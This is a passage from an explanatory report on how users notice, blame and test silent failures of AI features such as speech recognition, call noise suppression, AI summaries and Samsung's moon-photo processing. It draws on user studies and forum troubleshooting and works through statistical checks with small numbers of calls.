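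The other three studies, which took place online, tested ways to improve detection. Adding a pause between words helped, speeding the voice up to 300 words a minute made detection worse, and playing the text again made no difference. The last result makes sense because recognisers confuse words that sound alike, such as "Ruth" and "roof", and those words still sound alike when a synthetic voice reads the text back. Hearing "roof" a second time gives the listener little new information, whereas the mistake is obvious on a screen.

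These participants also had the task of finding errors. A person dictating a text on a crowded bus is thinking about other things, so the miss rate in daily life could well be higher.

*Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, by Hong, Vaing and colleagues, compared 12 blind and 12 sighted participants. The blind participants identified 42% of errors and the sighted participants 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many blind people listen to synthetic speech all day through screen readers, programs that read out what is on the display, so the result gives no support to the idea that experience with synthetic speech solves the problem of missed errors. However, with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

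Outside the laboratory, people can draw on more than what they hear. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in the United States about apps that describe what a phone's camera sees. All of them used such apps at least weekly. Before the interviews, the team asked each person to send three examples, covering results they trusted, doubted and were unsure about.

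Many of the participants' checks relied on other senses. One participant could tell a can of beans from a can of corn by shaking it. Another heard an app identify an item as possibly an ice pop, felt the packaging, and knew that it was corn on the cob. A third doubted an app that called a shirt light blue, because the fabric felt like the lavender one.

Participants also tested the apps on things they already knew. One pointed Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs, at a familiar bar and heard it list brands the bar did not sell. Such tests help users judge how far to trust an app on things they can't check. For important matters, several participants asked a sighted relative or friend. Alharbi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people asked hearing people they trusted whether a sound an app had reported was real.

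A second app was a less reliable check. When one participant photographed a room, two apps disagreed over whether an object was a clock or a hat. The disagreement showed that at least one app was wrong, but not what the object was. Agreement can also mislead, since two apps with similar training may make the same mistake.

Some errors were easy to catch because they produced nonsense. Participants knew that "dot corn" in a web address meant "dot com", and that "Heetos" were Cheetos. But when an app read "10/01" on some paperwork as October 1 instead of January 10, the result, like a fluent but wrong caption, contained nothing to suggest a problem.

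These interviews are good evidence of the methods blind people use, but not of how well those methods work, because participants couldn't describe errors they never noticed. The participants were also frequent users, recruited with help from the National Federation of the Blind, and they had opened each app on purpose. Unlike many users of default-on features, they knew that AI was producing the results and that the results were often wrong.

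### Knowing that software is involved

In *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) measured how many people knew that an algorithm, on by default, chooses which posts appear in Facebook's News Feed. They recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race and income. All but one used Facebook daily. The researchers asked each participant to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a public story, then asked whether it would appear in the participant's own feed.

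Of the 40 participants, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough. The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had displayed. Seven people discovered that friends they had thought inactive had been posting. A hidden post leaves no gap in the feed, so users can't tell whether Facebook hid a friend's post or the friend posted nothing.

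Most of the 15 who did know had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had compared how much they saw from different friends, or in a few cases had looked at a friend's page and found posts missing from their feed. Seven had reasoned that people with hundreds of friends post too much for one feed to hold. Only three had learned of the filter from other people or the news. (Some had more than one route.)

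People who knew that an algorithm filtered their Facebook feed used the site more actively. They visited about 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the rest, and none of the six people who had never adjusted what their feed showed knew about the filter. Exposure alone did not seem to help, since awareness had no noticeable link to how many years people had used Facebook, how many friends they had or how large a share of posts the algorithm hid.

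These averages are rough because the study had only 40 participants. The influence may also run the other way, since some participants said they had begun adjusting their feeds because they knew about the filter. The seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group offer a clearer explanation. All seven knew about the filter, and Facebook gave page managers figures on how many people each post had reached, a measure of the algorithm's effects that ordinary users never got.

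The proportion of users who know that social networks filter their feeds has probably risen since 2015. This knowledge does little to help someone whose voice disappears in a call, because noise suppression is a different feature in a different product, and the caller can't review the sounds it removed.

### Meeting the failure often enough

One strange result may come from a bad connection or a slip of the tongue, but a second or third makes a software fault more plausible. How soon a person suspects the software depends on how often the failure affects them.

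Suppose a captioning feature fails in 1% of one user's calls and 30% of another's. Over 20 calls, the first user has less than a 2% chance of encountering the failure at least twice, and the second has more than a 99% chance. When failures are uneven, the people most affected get much more evidence than the average user. But they may have no good result to compare with. Someone whose name comes out wrong every time could reasonably conclude that captions are just bad at names.

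Some faults are impossible to see in a single output. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, ran 200 generated news stories through the model behind Apple's summaries. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time for white characters, 64% for Black ones and over 80% for Hispanic or Asian ones. Each summary may be entirely accurate whether or not it mentions ethnicity, so the problem is visible only in the difference between the rates.

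A phone owner would have to collect roughly 47 summaries about white people and 47 about Hispanic or Asian people, and compare them all with the originals, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 53% and 80% at the usual level of statistical significance. AI Forensics could do this because Apple lets outside developers run the model, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains. Users can also pool what they have seen, but each must first suspect that there is something worth comparing.

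### Misses and false alarms

A person judging whether an output is wrong can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is accepting a real failure as correct, and a false alarm is taking a correct result for a failure. Trusting the October date would have been a miss. Another blind participant in *Misfitting With AI*, who worked in schools, had a false alarm when Be My AI reported a vending machine in the staff room. The report seemed odd because the participant had never come across one in a staff lounge, but a colleague confirmed that the machine was there.

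Psychologists describe this trade-off with signal detection theory. Every output strikes the user as more or less odd. Wrong outputs seem odder on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors sound natural and some correct results sound strange. The user becomes suspicious when the oddness passes a threshold, c. If correct outputs have an average oddness of 0, wrong ones an average of d, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then

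share of failures caught = 1 − Φ(c − d)

share of correct results doubted = 1 − Φ(c)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Lowering c increases both shares. Increasing d, the distance between the two averages, increases only the first.

A person who expects failures has good reason to lower the threshold, since a slight oddity is more likely to be a real error if errors are common. They catch more failures as a result, and also doubt more results that are fine. The table uses invented values to show the effect on 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

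| User | c | d | Failures caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 65 |
| Suspicious | 0.5 | 1.5 | 17 | 302 |
| Trusting, with a good comparison | 1.5 | 3 | 19 | 65 |

The suspicious user catches seven more failures but also raises 237 more false alarms. Most outputs are correct, so doubting even a modest share of them produces many false alarms. A good comparison, such as Shull's Instagram copy, catches more failures and raises fewer false alarms than suspicion alone.

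*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* warns that infrequent errors can lull users into trusting a recogniser. As a feature improves, users may therefore miss a larger share of its remaining errors.

Warnings can also affect the threshold. When Apple brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, it put them in italics and labelled them as AI summaries (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). Users who turned them on saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). Users can learn from this that software wrote the text, which many may not have realised. But the warning applies equally to every summary, so it doesn't help them pick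 out a false one. Few people will open every alert to check, since summaries are meant to save them from doing that.

A more useful warning would single out the doubtful results. The study of confidence scores tried this by slowing the synthetic voice only where the recogniser's confidence was low. Participants detected 12% more errors than when the whole recording was slower, and spent less time listening. The 12% is a relative gain, so someone who had caught 50 of 100 errors would now catch 56. Blind people in *Misfitting With AI* disagreed about whether they wanted confidence ratings. Some expected to save time by discarding doubtful results quickly, while others thought the extra information would interrupt what they were doing.

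## Whom people blame and how they work around the failure

A person who has noticed something wrong still has to decide what caused it. When a voice goes missing from a call, the fault could lie with the speaker, the listener, the network, the phone or the noise suppressor, and the symptom can be the same in every case. People act on the cause they suspect:

| Suspected cause | What the person is likely to do | Result if the noise suppressor is at fault |
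|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own voice | Speak louder, more slowly or closer to the phone | May help, without showing why |
| The other person | Ask them to turn up the volume or listen harder | No change |
| The network | Hang up and call back, or move nearer the router | No change |
| The phone | Restart it, clean the microphone or buy another | Same failure on the same model |
| The AI component | Look for a setting, try another app or complain to the developer | May end the failure |

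Only someone who suspects the AI component has much reason to tell its developer.

### Folk theories

A folk theory is a user's own account of how a system works. Some Facebook users who didn't know about the News Feed filter, for example, thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast. A folk theory can be useful without being right in detail. The Pixel owners who blamed Clear Calling were at least looking for the fault in the phone's software rather than in their child's voice.

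Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, collected such theories from 215 users of voice technology in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. The participants were mostly Black, Creole, Caribbean Hispanic or Native American, and spoke varieties of English that speech technology tends to neglect. One participant thought the software needed a better database of people's language habits. Another, of Guyanese heritage, wanted an Alexa that knew Caribbean Creole. A third kept calm after errors by remembering that "it's learning".

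People who think a recogniser lacks examples of their speech may offer some, and 75.5% of the participants said they would give voice samples. Those who think it is still learning have a reason to keep using it while they wait for it to improve. This works only if the product adapts to its user or the company collects the failed attempts, and users usually can't tell whether either happens.

### Self-blame

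For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues had 30 Black Americans keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. The participants answered questions and recorded short videos on their phones, sometimes right after using a voice feature, so the study relied less on memory than a single interview would.

Five of the 30 participants blamed the errors on how they had spoken, such as speaking too fast. Most blamed the technology. Nine said it wasn't designed for accents and slang, six said it didn't understand their speech patterns, and three said nobody had programmed it to understand the words or ethnic names they used.

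The team screened 1,865 people and accepted only those who already believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke, so these figures don't show how often Black users in general blame themselves. All 30 participants thought their speech set off errors, but most blamed the technology for failing to handle it. Still, 28 had changed how they spoke to get better results, and 20 said having to do so bothered them.

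People sometimes blame themselves even when they know the technology is at fault. A Navajo speaker in Liang and Wassink's study felt that voice technology was "not something that was made for me", yet always wondered "what am I doing wrong" when it failed. Another participant in Tucson asked, "why am I the only one struggling with this". Users are more likely to ask this when the product works for most people around them.

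Self-blame may also keep people using a product that fails them. The Gulf Coast participants expressed the most self-blame and were the most likely to accept the failures and carry on. Of these participants, 36.1% said they stopped using the product when it failed, compared with 80.0% in Tucson. But the Tucson group had just 25 people, and the groups differed in age, gender and how the researchers recruited them, so other explanations are possible.

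New users may also blame their own lack of skill. Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Kind of Like Code-Switching*, studied 30 Black older adults from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit. The participants kept a five-day diary of health questions, gave interviews and then asked questions of a Google Home, a speaker with a voice assistant. More than half had never used such a device. All but two had trouble with the phrase that activates it, and many blamed their own technological skills when it did not understand them.

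Some failures gave participants few clues about what had gone wrong. One asked, "I'm a borderline diabetic, is there any information on preventions for diabetes?" The device interrupted before the question ended and gave general information on glucose intolerance. Because the answer was on a related subject, a user could easily mistake it for a poor answer to the whole question, when the device had processed only half of it.

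Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains more of the breakdowns than age does. Several participants said they had to use standard English to be understood, which supports a role for dialect. But the study had no comparison group of white or more experienced users, and forgetting a wake phrase is a common problem for beginners of any background.

### An experiment on the effects of errors

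Diaries and interviews can't separate the effect of errors from the mood in which people remember them. Wenzel and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023). A microaggression is a brief everyday slight, intended or not, that conveys a negative view of someone's race. Asking someone to repeat themselves because of their accent can be a microaggression.

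The 108 participants, 54 Black and 54 white, joined a video call to try what they thought was a new voice assistant. They asked it for things like the weather, a song or a timer, but the researchers chose and played every reply. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an assistant that got either five of its 14 replies wrong (35.7%) or only one (7.1%). The errors didn't depend on what participants said or how they spoke, so each version made the same errors for Black and white participants.

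Participants then rated 60 emotions and completed questionnaires on self-consciousness, self-esteem, regard for their social groups, and the assistant itself. Black participants who encountered more errors were more self-conscious than those who encountered one, and had less positive feelings, lower self-esteem and lower regard for their groups. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. White participants rated the error-prone assistant slightly higher (5.06 compared with 4.77), a difference that could be due to chance. Only their self-esteem seemed to suffer, and it suffered less than Black participants' did.

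This is strong evidence that the same errors can affect two groups differently, at least right after a short session, but weaker evidence about blame. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that Black participants took the errors personally while white participants attributed them to outside causes, but the questionnaires measured feelings, not whom or what participants blamed. Also, three of the five errors were open admissions such as "I didn't understand what you said". Only two were silent. The assistant played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's in one, and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30 in the other.

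A product's wording can steer blame away from the user. In *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) looked for replies that would make errors less hurtful to multicultural users. One approach was "blame redirection", which Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek To Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants* describes as explaining the error without faulting the user. But a product can explain only the errors it detects, so blame redirection doesn't help with silent failures.

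### Blaming the connection

On a video call, the network is an obvious thing to blame when something goes wrong. Wu (2023), in *The World is Designed for Fluent People*, interviewed 13 adults in the United States and Britain who stutter, none of whom described their stutter as severe. A long silent block can look just like a lost connection, or like the end of what the speaker had to say. One participant worried that others on a call would assume she had finished and change the subject, whereas in person they could see from her body that she was still trying to speak.

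Three of the 13 participants used this confusion to blame the internet for their blocks and pauses. They had good reason to, since people who stutter face prejudice at work and most of the participants disclosed their stutter there only selectively. But a colleague who believes the connection dropped has no reason to allow the speaker more time in the next meeting.

### Six kinds of workaround

A workaround avoids a failure without repairing its cause. The percentages below come from Liang and Wassink's participants, who could choose several answers.

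| Workaround | Share who used it | Main cost, and who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Altering one's speech | 60% to 73%, depending on the change* | Attention and discomfort, for the speaker |
| Repeating | 83% | Time, for the speaker and anyone listening |
| Changing a setting | Not asked | Effort for the user, sometimes noise for others |
| Changing device or app | Not asked | Money or effort, for the user and their contacts |
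| Asking someone else to speak | 22% | Privacy for the user, time for the helper |
| Giving up | 50% | Loss of the feature, for the user |

*Of the 129 participants outside Atlanta, where the questionnaire listed the changes separately: new wording, clearer pronunciation, slower speech or a louder voice.

People who alter their speech have to think about how they speak as well as what to say. One Gulf Coast participant put on a "white voice" for Siri when a request was urgent. Harrington and colleagues' participants compared this with code-switching, changing one's language, dialect or manner to suit the setting, as many Black Americans do at work. "We do it all the time," one said. Another would have had to write her questions down first, and a third said that working out how to ask was defeating the purpose. AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024) reports speech measurements that fit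 these accounts. In a study of voice technology, speakers of African American English adjusted their rate and pitch to their audience.

Users can repeat themselves without knowing what went wrong, which may be why repeating was the most common response. It works well when the error came from a temporary noise, such as a passing lorry, but an identical second attempt is likely to fail too when the cause is the speaker's accent.

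Changing a setting is the easiest workaround if the setting exists and the user can find it. Eight of Wu's 13 participants hid the picture of themselves that video-call programs display by default, because watching themselves stutter was stressful and distracting. Hiding it doesn't affect the other people on the call. Turning off noise suppression may make the speaker's voice come through better, but everyone else then hears background noise, such as a dishwasher.

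Whether a user can change apps also depends on other people. One of Wu's participants held every meeting he organised on Zoom because a rival product from Meta did not let him hide his own picture, but a job applicant usually has to accept the employer's choice of program. Voice assistant users can avoid speech recognition by typing, as Lea and colleagues note, though this doesn't help someone whose hands are busy.

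Asking someone else to speak shifts the work to that person. On a Pixel 7, a parent could repeat to the grandmother everything a child said, but she still wouldn't hear the child's voice, which was presumably the point of the call.

People can stop using part of a feature or all of it. In *StepWrite*'s (2025) comparison of writing tools, many people who were dictating stopped speaking their punctuation and then had to fix long run-on sentences by hand. Several non-native speakers abandoned Microsoft Word's voice commands even though they had a printed list of them. Some of Harrington and colleagues' participants dropped a health question and asked about something else, which could have more serious consequences than poor punctuation in an email.

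The 50% figure for giving up in Liang and Wassink's survey is harder to interpret. They describe it as complete discontinuation, but all their participants reported using voice technology regularly. Many who chose "stop using technology" may have meant that they stopped using it for that task or dropped one product.

### How workarounds hide the failure

Liang and Wassink point out that accuracy figures leave out the work users do to be understood. That work can also make a product appear to perform better in its usage data than it does. None of these studies examined a company's logs, but a made-up example shows how large the distortion could be.

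Suppose a voice assistant has 20,000 users who each make 10 requests a week. It gets 40% of requests wrong for 1,000 of them and 5% wrong for everyone else. Some months later the recogniser is exactly the same, but the 1,000 affected users have settled into workarounds:

| What they do now | People | Requests a week | Failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak carefully | 400 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Repeat each failed request once | 100 | 1,400 | 560 |
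| Have someone else speak | 50 | 500 | 25 |
| Use another product | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Give up | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,900 | 985 |

The failure rate for this group has fallen from 40% to 17%. Across all users it has fallen from 6.8% to 5.4%, and total requests are down by only 2%. A developer who watched those overall figures would conclude that the assistant was getting slightly better, even though 450 of the people it served worst have left and 400 others are altering their voices to use it.

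Real logs could be even more misleading, because the example assumes that the developer can identify every failure. When an assistant plays the wrong song, the log may record only that it played a song. A satisfaction survey of current users would also miss the 450 who left. And if the developer trained the next version on recordings of everyday use, those recordings would contain the careful speech of the 400 and very little of their normal speech.

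Some workarounds leave traces. Two nearly identical requests a few seconds apart suggest that the first one failed, and a transcript that the user immediately rewrites suggests that the transcription failed. In the example, the tenth of affected users who repeat themselves produce 57% of the group's recorded failures. A developer who followed individual users over time could also see 450 of them stop using the assistant, although people abandon voice assistants for other reasons too, such as boredom.

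### When a workaround is enough

A quick workaround is often sensible for users, who want an answer and have no duty to improve the product. One of Harrington and colleagues' participants asked the Google Home to name some blood pressure medicines, and it replied that it could not help. She then told it to list the blood pressure medications on the market, and it listed eight. Rewording was much faster than reporting the failure to Google could have been.

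Other workarounds don't last as long. One of Wu's participants used an app that played his voice back to him with a 60-millisecond delay, which can temporarily make people who stutter more fluent. He spoke with "perfect fluency" in a job interview and got the job. The effect wore off soon after he started work, and he felt guilty and worried that his supervisor might think he had cheated.

A workaround can also point to the cause. A young Texan in Mengesha and colleagues' study noticed that voice technology gave different results when she did not use her usual dialect, which is good reason to suspect that the dialect mattered. But people who speak carefully for a machine tend to change several things at once. They may slow down, raise their voice and choose plainer words, so if the next attempt succeeds, they can't tell which change helped.

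## How people test a suspicion at home

Changing one thing at a time can turn a workaround into a test. People on support forums seldom call this an experiment, but the same five tests turn up in thread after thread:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the feature off | The feature matters, if the failure stops | Whether the switch turned everything off, if the failure continues |
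| Swap the microphone, device or app | The cause lies in whatever the user replaced, if the failure stops | Which part of it, since a new phone changes many things at once |
| Swap the speaker, or change the pitch | The failure depends on the voice | Whether pitch, loudness or distance from the phone matters |
| Record on the device and play it back | The microphone works, if the recording is good | Whether the software treats calls differently |
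| Find out what the other side heard | Whether anything went wrong | Where between the two people it went wrong |

### Checking a lisp

In March 2023, forum user 345345345345 reported that Zoom was clipping the start of some colleagues' "s" sounds, so that they seemed to lisp (*Zoom noise suppression effect seems to be creating a "lisp" for some users*). The user suspected Zoom's automatic noise suppression, which is on by default according to Zoom's *Sound options*. The suspicion was reasonable because software could mistake the high-pitched hiss of an "s" for noise.

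Two people in the thread went to an emergency room because colleagues thought they were having a stroke. One spent $2,500 on medical bills before blaming Zoom. The other's colleagues called an ambulance during a meeting in January 2024. Blood tests and a CT scan found nothing, and that person then started testing the software.

This second user recorded themselves in Zoom and heard the lisp. It didn't appear with their regular microphone, so their speech wasn't the cause. It did appear on two work computers with the same model of webcam, so a single faulty machine was unlikely. Zoom had switched to the webcam's microphone after an update, and noise suppression was on high. The user doesn't mention trying the webcam with suppression off, so the webcam alone could have caused the lisp. This is less likely because other people in the thread had the lisp with and without an external microphone.

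Several users tried the switch, with mixed results. One turned off high suppression and the lisp went away. Another got rid of it only by choosing "Original sound for musicians", a setting that is supposed to disable noise suppression. In October 2023 a third user, who had that setting enabled, joined their wife's meeting from the same room. Every "s" was harsh and exaggerated through headphones but normal without them. Comparing the original with the output is a good way to confirm that something altered the sound. But an exaggerated "s" is a different symptom from a clipped one and may have had a different cause, possibly the headphones.

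Swapping equipment can be expensive. In January 2025 a user in the Zoom "lisp" thread reported buying a new iPhone and hearing the same fault on it.

### Swapping phones, apps and voices

Marcel's Fairphone 5 lost his two children's voices in WhatsApp, Signal and Google Meet. Three apps from different companies are unlikely to share a bug, so he had good reason to suspect the phone. His ordinary calls over the mobile network worked, as did video calls through a Bluetooth headset. Two other owners in the thread lost children's voices on ordinary calls too, so the fault may have varied with the carrier or the phone's software version.

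One of those owners then found that the child's voice disappeared only on speakerphone. But switching off speakerphone changes several things at once. The child has to hold the phone, which brings the microphone closer, and the phone may use a different microphone. Fairphone's support staff explained that the left-side microphone mostly handles speakerphone and video calls. Marcel had tested all three microphones on his phone and they worked, so distance and the processing of speakerphone calls remain possible explanations.

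A support agent told one of the Fairphone parents that Google's Pixel had the same problem and pointed to the Pixel 7 Pro thread. A similar complaint about another manufacturer's phone makes a defective batch of Fairphones a less likely cause and a shared approach to noise suppression a more likely one, but it doesn't show that the two phones share code.

A parent in *Microphone noise cancellation issues FP5 FP6* found that the grandparents could hear the children when they called back on an iPhone, but that a newer Fairphone 6 had the same fault as the Fairphone 5. The parent concluded that some Android phones had the problem and that Apple didn't "at all". One iPhone was too little evidence for that, and in 2024 Nehabansal complained in *How to undo cancellation of background noise in my iPhone 14 Pro?* that an iPhone was removing a baby's voice from video calls to the grandparents.

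Families often compare how different voices come through on a call without planning to. In the forum thread *Background noise cancelling/ voice suppression*, chilt's relatives could hear chilt perfectly on a Moto g50 but not chilt's three-year-old son, who seemed to be miming. The same thing happened in every app and with every relative. This rules out a dead microphone or a problem with one relative's hearing. It doesn't show that the child's pitch was the cause, because a small child may also be quieter or farther from the phone. A forum adviser rightly asked what happened if chilt held the phone up to the boy's mouth.

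Talking at the same time can also spoil the comparison. The University of Chichester's *Noise suppression*, a help page for staff and students, warns that suppression in Microsoft Teams focuses on the loudest voice in a room and can cut out the others. A parent who speaks while the child is speaking may therefore cause the failure. It is better for them to take turns, speaking from the same seat and at about the same volume.

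Comparing two sounds from one person avoids some of these problems. In *Microphone muting laughter during calls*, the owner of a Nothing Phone 3a found that people on WhatsApp could hear them talk but not laugh. The person and the phone were the same for both sounds, so the type of sound probably mattered.

A member of the Fairphone forum suggested a more careful test for children's voices. The parent would record the child, make copies at different pitches and play them all into a call to find the pitch at which the voice cut out. Every copy would contain the same words, but the parent would still need to match the volume. On the Pixel 7, a child who spoke in a deeper tone could be heard, but deepening one's voice can also make it louder. There may also be no single cut-off, since a neural network responds to more than pitch.

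### Recording at both ends

Petra Hall, a Swedish Zoom user who can speak only in a whisper, described her tests in *Does Zoom discriminate voice handicap?* (2022). After she bought a new MacBook, everyone in her meetings complained that her sound broke up. She tried the built-in microphone, a wired one and a Bluetooth headset, and all three broke up in Zoom but were fine in a voice memo. Then she used the microphone test in Zoom's settings, which plays the user's voice back, and heard the breaks herself.

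The memo ruled out the microphones, and Zoom's test made the other participants and their connections unlikely causes, so the fault lay in Zoom or in how the computer supplied sound to it. Hall suspected that Zoom was treating her whisper as noise. A Zoom employee suggested lowering the noise suppression from "Auto" to "Low", and Hall said she would try it in her next meeting.

A single recording can mislead someone testing a phone. Google's *Others can't hear me on phone calls* tells Pixel owners to check the bottom microphone with the Recorder app and the top one by filming a video. These tests are a good way to find a broken microphone, but a parent who hears their child clearly in the video might conclude that the whole phone works, when the test has checked only part of it.

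A local recording can be more informative when it reproduces the problem than when it sounds fine. In *How to disable noise suppression when an application is using the microphone* (2022), a Windows 11 user tried to record a choir rehearsal in the audio editor Audacity and got only the speech. No call was in progress, so neither the network nor a meeting program could have removed the singing.

The most direct check is to listen from the other end of the call. In *Teams Audio quality is very poor / pathetic*, Kinnz1720 joined a Teams meeting from a spouse's account to hear what colleagues heard, and "sounded horrible". The same microphone was clear in Google Hangouts. Asking a relative "can you hear her?" is easier but less reliable, because people often say yes to be polite or guess the missing words. Asking them to repeat an unexpected phrase makes both less likely.

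### The blurred moon

All these tests require someone to know the ground truth. In March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos found a way to create it for moon photographs taken with Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra. These were surprisingly detailed at high zoom, and owners had argued for years about whether the camera really captured that detail.

The user started with a sharp picture of the moon from the internet and shrank it, as MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) describes. The smaller picture measured 170 by 170 pixels, according to Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?*. The user then blurred it, displayed it on a monitor, turned off the lights and photographed the screen with the phone. The photograph contained sharp detail.

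Software can sometimes reverse part of a blur, but 28,900 pixels cannot hold the fine detail of the original, so any such detail in the photograph had to come from somewhere other than the screen. An ordinary photograph of the moon could not have shown this, because nobody knows exactly how much detail reached the phone's lens.

In a second test, the user photographed two blurred images of the moon, one full and one cut in half. HotHardware's *Are Samsung’s Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?* reports that only the full one gained detail. General sharpening should have affected both, so the phone was probably recognising the moon and processing it differently. HotHardware inferred that the phone was overlaying a stored picture on the photograph, but the test can't establish that, because a neural network trained on pictures of the moon could produce the same detail without storing any of them.

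Samsung denied using an overlay. It told PetaPixel that its Scene Optimizer recognises the moon, combines several shots and then uses AI to enhance the details (*Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*, 2023). Users can turn Scene Optimizer off.

Laptop Mag's reviewer and more than half a dozen colleagues could not reproduce the first test, even with the same starting image. The reviewer listed possible differences, including the phone's software version, room brightness, the amount of blur and the monitor. But Laptop Mag's *Samsung refutes 'fake' Moon shot claims* describes an example Samsung later published, in which a blurry moon stayed almost unchanged with Scene Optimizer off and became much sharper with it on. This strongly supports the Reddit user's main finding, because Samsung had the most reason to dispute it.

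People still dispute how far the test applies to normal use. Samsung (2023) promised to reduce "potential confusion" between taking a picture of the real moon and taking one of an image of it, which implies that the phone had processed the image as if it were the real moon. The objection has some merit, because the real moon gives the camera more detail than the blurred picture did. The test shows that the software can add detail that was not in front of the lens, but not how much it adds to a photograph of the real moon.

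### Two voices, two settings

Swapping the speaker shows whether the voice matters, and switching the feature off shows whether the feature matters. To find out whether the feature fails for a particular voice, a family needs to combine them. Suppose a parent and child each make six calls with noise suppression on and six with it off, and the grandmother notes the calls in which she can't hear the speaker:

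| | Suppression on | Suppression off |
|---|---|---|
| Adult's voice | 0 of 6 calls fail | 0 of 6 calls fail |
| Child's voice | 5 of 6 calls fail | 0 of 6 calls fail |

Most parents in the threads had only the results in the left-hand column, where the adult's voice comes through and the child's does not. Those results could mean that suppression is removing the child's voice or that the child is too quiet for the microphone. The child's calls with suppression off distinguish the two, because a voice too quiet for the microphone would fail in those calls too.

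Turning suppression off lowers the child's failure rate by 83 percentage points and the adult's by zero. The difference between those two numbers, called an interaction, measures how much more the feature harms the child's calls. Other patterns would suggest other causes:

- If the child's calls fail under both settings, the cause may be distance, the microphone or a second filter that the switch doesn't control.
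- If both people's calls fail only with suppression on, the feature is damaging speech in general.
- If calls fail in all four cells, the connection or the grandmother's phone is a better suspect.

Even the first pattern doesn't show which quality of the child's voice matters. The parent could test this with a few more calls, speaking softly from the child's seat. If those fail too, loudness is a more likely cause than pitch.

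Fairphone owners could not fill in the right-hand column because they found no switch for the filter. Their closest substitute was turning speakerphone on or off, which has the distance and microphone problems described above.

### How many calls are enough

One good call after changing a setting proves little if the fault comes and goes. Suppose a fraction p of calls fail. If the calls are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more or less likely, the chance of n good calls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the user needs that figure to be 5% or less, which requires

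n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Rounding up to whole calls gives:

| Share of calls that fail | Calls needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 5 |

A family that loses the child's voice in half of its calls can learn a lot from an afternoon of test calls, but few families will have the patience to test a failure that affects one call in 20. A couple of good calls also don't prove that a repair worked. If half of all calls used to fail, two calls in a row would succeed by chance a quarter of the time after a setting was changed, even if the change did nothing.

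In the family's test, five of the child's six calls failed with suppression on and none of six with it off. Fisher's exact test, a method for small samples, gives the chance of a split this extreme if the switch makes no difference. In that case the five failures could have landed on any five of the 12 calls with equal probability. There are 792 ways to choose five calls from 12, and only six of them put all five failures among the six calls with suppression on:

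C(6,5) × C(6,0) / C(12,5) = 6 × 1 / 792 ≈ 0.0076

That is about 0.8%. This one-sided probability is appropriate if the family predicted beforehand that suppression would make things worse. If the opposite result would have impressed them equally, the figure doubles to 1.5%. Either figure is the chance of getting this result if the switch does nothing, not the chance that the switch does nothing.

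Six good calls also don't prove that turning suppression off cures the fault completely. Even if each call still had a 39% chance of failing, the family would get six good calls in a row about 5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the two groups of calls differ only by chance and the switch setting. Making all the "on" calls on Monday and all the "off" calls on Saturday breaks this assumption, since the network or the software could have changed in between. Drawing the order from a hat is better. The grandmother should not know which setting is in use. The family should decide in advance how many calls to make and what counts as a failure, because otherwise they may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look convincing.

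The family also has to choose the comparison before seeing the results. Suppose they made the 12 calls without a plan and noted ten things about each, such as the app, the room, the time of day and whether the child was standing. Then they looked for whichever one best separated the failures from the good calls. If each of the ten divides the calls six and six, and none has anything to do with the fault or with the others, the chance that at least one gives a split as extreme as the family's, in either direction, is

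1 − (1 − 12/792)¹⁰ ≈ 14%

A pattern found this way is still worth following up, but the family should test it on new calls. Owners in the Fairphone thread came close to doing this. One noticed the link with speakerphone, and another later reported that their three-year-old could not be heard on speakerphone even when screaming, but had no trouble being heard with it off. The second report is better evidence for the link, although its writer may have read the earlier post and known what to look for.

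### Why a careful test can still mislead

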